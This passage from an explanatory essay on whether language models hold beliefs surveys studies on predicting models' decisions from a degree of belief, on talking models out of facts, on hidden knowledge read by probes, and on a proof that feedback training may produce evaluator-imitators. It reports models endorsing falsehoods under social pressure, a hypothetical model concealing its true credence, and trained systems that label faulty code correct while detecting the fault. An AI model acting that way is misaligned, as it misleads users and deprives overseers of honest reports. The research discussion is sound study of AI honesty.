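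| Intellectual virtue | Linda Zagzebski | It believes the fact, and only the aim of truth led it to do so |
| Successful prediction | J. L. Austin | It probably believes the fact and the relevant facts that go with it |

The version based on Sartwell requires logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows, so it is too strict for people, let alone models. The version based on Austin is more realistic. For example, if engineers edit a model to output that Lionel Messi has joined a different football team, the model's answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in should also change.

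The version based on Williamson depends on what a knowledge bank is. Fierro and colleagues mention an extreme interpretation under which a model knows whatever it outputs. Williamson would not accept this, since he holds that one can know only what is true. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two professions preferred different definitions. But four of the five definitions require belief, so evidence about whether models have beliefs matters for anyone who prefers one of those four.

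### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder, in their study of September 2026, asked whether we can predict a model's answers by supposing that it has a degree of belief. They tested nine models on three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each:

- whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, given some medical and personal details
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf
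- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result

Each model received 16 separate prompts about every case. Three were different ways of asking how likely something was, and the other 13 were requests for a yes-or-no decision.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt is an instruction to act if the probability is above one third. The second offers a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. If the probability is *p*, the average gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. In the third, missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so acting is again worthwhile above one third. A model that has a definite degree of belief and decides only by the average result should therefore make the same decision all three times.

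Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. If P is the probability that the model says yes to a decision, they assume that

log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β log(*z*/(1 − *z*)).

β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and α and β together determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. If that point is one third and β is 4, a model with a degree of belief of 0.5 will say yes about 94 percent of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 0.2 about 6 percent of the time. If β is only 0.5, those figures are 59 and 41 percent, so the belief is a much weaker predictor of the answer.

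Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases, then tested predictions on new ones. They inferred *z* from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also predicted the answers from the decisions in the same way. They measured concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

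Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the method had merely learned each model's habits with each type of prompt. They fitted it to two of the three ways of posing the decisions and predicted answers to the third, then did the same with the three subjects. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for weaker ones. Weaker models also tended to respond differently to equivalent prompts, often acting only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. For the most capable models, asking only for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive success that came from using all the other answers.

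When Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's estimates depend on the reasoning before them, they also gave it all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

Smolin and Wilder say that they are measuring only how useful it is to attribute beliefs to models, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Some caution is reasonable, because a spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with the required threshold would have excellent concordance, but few people would say that it believed a patient was ill. The language models are better candidates because they can do this with very different subjects and nobody built them just to make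 these decisions. That may be enough for an interpretationist to say that they have beliefs.

The experiment also wouldn't satisfy Flint. A model whose degree of belief about a patient was 0.8 could hide this by giving all 16 answers as if it were 0.1. A single number would still predict its answers very well, but it wouldn't be the model's actual degree of belief.

### Talking a model out of a fact

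Someone can have a definite belief and still give it up too easily. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to get models to abandon five facts: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They call a belief core if many other beliefs depend on it. They expect a person to keep such a belief even when she can't answer an argument against it, much as most people would still believe that 2 + 2 = 4 after losing an argument with a clever sceptic.

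Sokol and colleagues pressed the models to give up facts without offering any specific evidence against them. They told each model that it had only learned patterns from data, or asked it to show trust in a friend. They also used the model's earlier concessions against it and criticised the way it argued. A model gave in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment about the truth. They ran five fresh conversations for each model and fact, and counted a failure if the model gave in during any of them.

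All eight models that Sokol and colleagues tested from October 2025 gave in, typically after three to eight turns. Some agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user said that the two of them were friends and that friends should trust each other. When the researchers tested eight successors in February 2026, some, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the earlier methods, but the researchers eventually found a way to make every model give in. Newer models often began by conceding that their confidence merely reflected their training data, and then treated this as a reason to doubt the fact.

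These results show that the failures happen but not how often. A model that gave in only one time in five would still have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of failing at least once in the five conversations, if they were independent. Sokol and colleagues also describe their procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that each conversation stops when the model gives in and in another that it continues for all 20 turns. They didn't try the same arguments on people or compare these facts with less central ones. They conclude only that the models did not always protect the five facts, which leaves open whether models have other core beliefs.

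This is compatible with what Smolin and Wilder found, because losing a belief under pressure doesn't show that someone never had it. A juror may have a definite opinion that the defendant is guilty, and show it in everything she says, before the other jurors wear her down.

It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only their answers. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it described ships that shrink with distance without dipping below the horizon. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that a model might write this while merely supposing that the Earth is flat. Asking the model, later in the same conversation, to work out the shortest route from Sydney to Santiago would help distinguish the two. If it still calculated the route on a sphere, it would be relying on the Earth being round.

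### Answers that a model never gives

A model may also contain information that doesn't show up in its answers at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some method of scoring answers separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

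They then compare scores based on the model's outputs with scores from a probe that reads its activations. In one example, they asked the model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model's most likely answer was "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The list contained two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs in the right order | K |
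|---|---|---|
| How likely the model is to produce the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| How likely the model is to call the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| A probe reading the model's activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who made a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. On average, the probe's K was 40 percent higher than the best output-based method's, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. The researchers also had each model produce 1,000 answers to each question. In 9 percent of the questions, the correct answer never appeared, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer when the researchers added it.

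The researchers call this hidden knowledge and compare it to a word on the tip of one's tongue. Although they supplied the right answer, they put it in a list with many wrong ones and trained the probe on other questions, so the information the probe used to pick it out must have come largely from the model. Similarly, if a patient could reliably pick out his daughter's name from such a list, we would say that he at least partly remembered it.

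The patient, however, would pick out the name himself, whereas here the probe picks out the answer. The model does worse than the probe when asked directly whether each answer is true. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain information a probe can use, but not that the model can use all of it, so some of this hidden knowledge may fail Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and asked each question in only one way.

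### Changing what is inside

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing it and seeing what happens, which is much harder to do with a person. In 2023 Kenneth Li and his colleagues did this with a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe detected a different position, the model began to predict moves that were legal in the new position. So the model was using the information about the board to predict moves.

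Gekhman and colleagues mention similar work on facts, in which researchers steered models into correctly answering questions the models had previously got wrong. Beckmann and Butlin changed how a chatbot described itself by altering stored activations, which also shows that such states affect behaviour.

The change in the model's behaviour also has to make sense given what the state is supposed to represent, as it did in Othello. A surgeon can make a patient's arm rise by stimulating his brain, but this doesn't show that she has changed his beliefs. If engineers altered a state that seemed to represent the belief that a bridge is open, the model should stop recommending routes across the bridge and say that it is closed when asked. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of Austria is, should stay the same.

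### What feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one common way of training a system to say what it believes can't be guaranteed to work. They distinguish truthfulness, which is giving the true answer, from honesty, which is giving the answer one thinks most likely to be true. If a football referee's assistants are right 99 percent of the time, and the referee calls a player offside because of a rare mistake by them, the call is honest but not truthful.

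Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose an engineer checks its answers on 1,000 programs without making a mistake. A system could get full marks by judging every program correctly and honestly reporting its judgments, or by predicting what the engineer would say and giving that answer. The two approaches produce different answers only when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system labels that program faulty, while the other labels it correct, even if it has detected the fault.

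The proof generalises this example. It assumes that:

- the developers give feedback only on what the system does, so the feedback doesn't depend on its internal states
- the training method has no preference among systems that perform as well as possible in every training situation
- the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations

Under these conditions, training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of answering honestly, because both behaviours receive the same marks throughout training.

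The situation is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. If the engineer wrongly passes 10 of the 1,000 programs and the system can learn which kinds of fault he misses, an honest system gets 990 marks and an imitator gets 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that performs as well as possible under these conditions is an imitator.

The title of Friedl and colleagues' paper sounds more pessimistic than its theorem, which shows only that training on correct feedback *may* produce an imitator. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem doesn't show whether this makes honesty more or less likely than imitation. They also assume that the system has beliefs and divides up the world the same way its developers do, so their proof is no evidence that language models believe anything.

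The theorem does not cover feedback that depends on a system's internal states, which is left for future work. Such feedback is closer to what Flint wanted, but a probe faces a similar problem. Training a probe to detect truth usually requires sentences labeled true or false, and people can only label what they can check. Among those sentences, the true ones are also the ones a careful person would judge to be true. A probe could therefore learn to detect what people would judge to be true, and go wrong on the questions where we most need its help.

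Developers can check whether a model's beliefs are coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model with coherent beliefs shouldn't be confident that it's odd and also confident that it's even. Developers can also test whether a system uses the information it stores. An engineer worried about Flint's robot vacuum cleaner could look for internal states that predict what people in the house will do next, alter those states, and see whether the machine changes its route. If it did, she would have good evidence that it was using a model of human behaviour. But like measuring semantic information over too short a period, this test would miss a model that the machine wasn't using yet.
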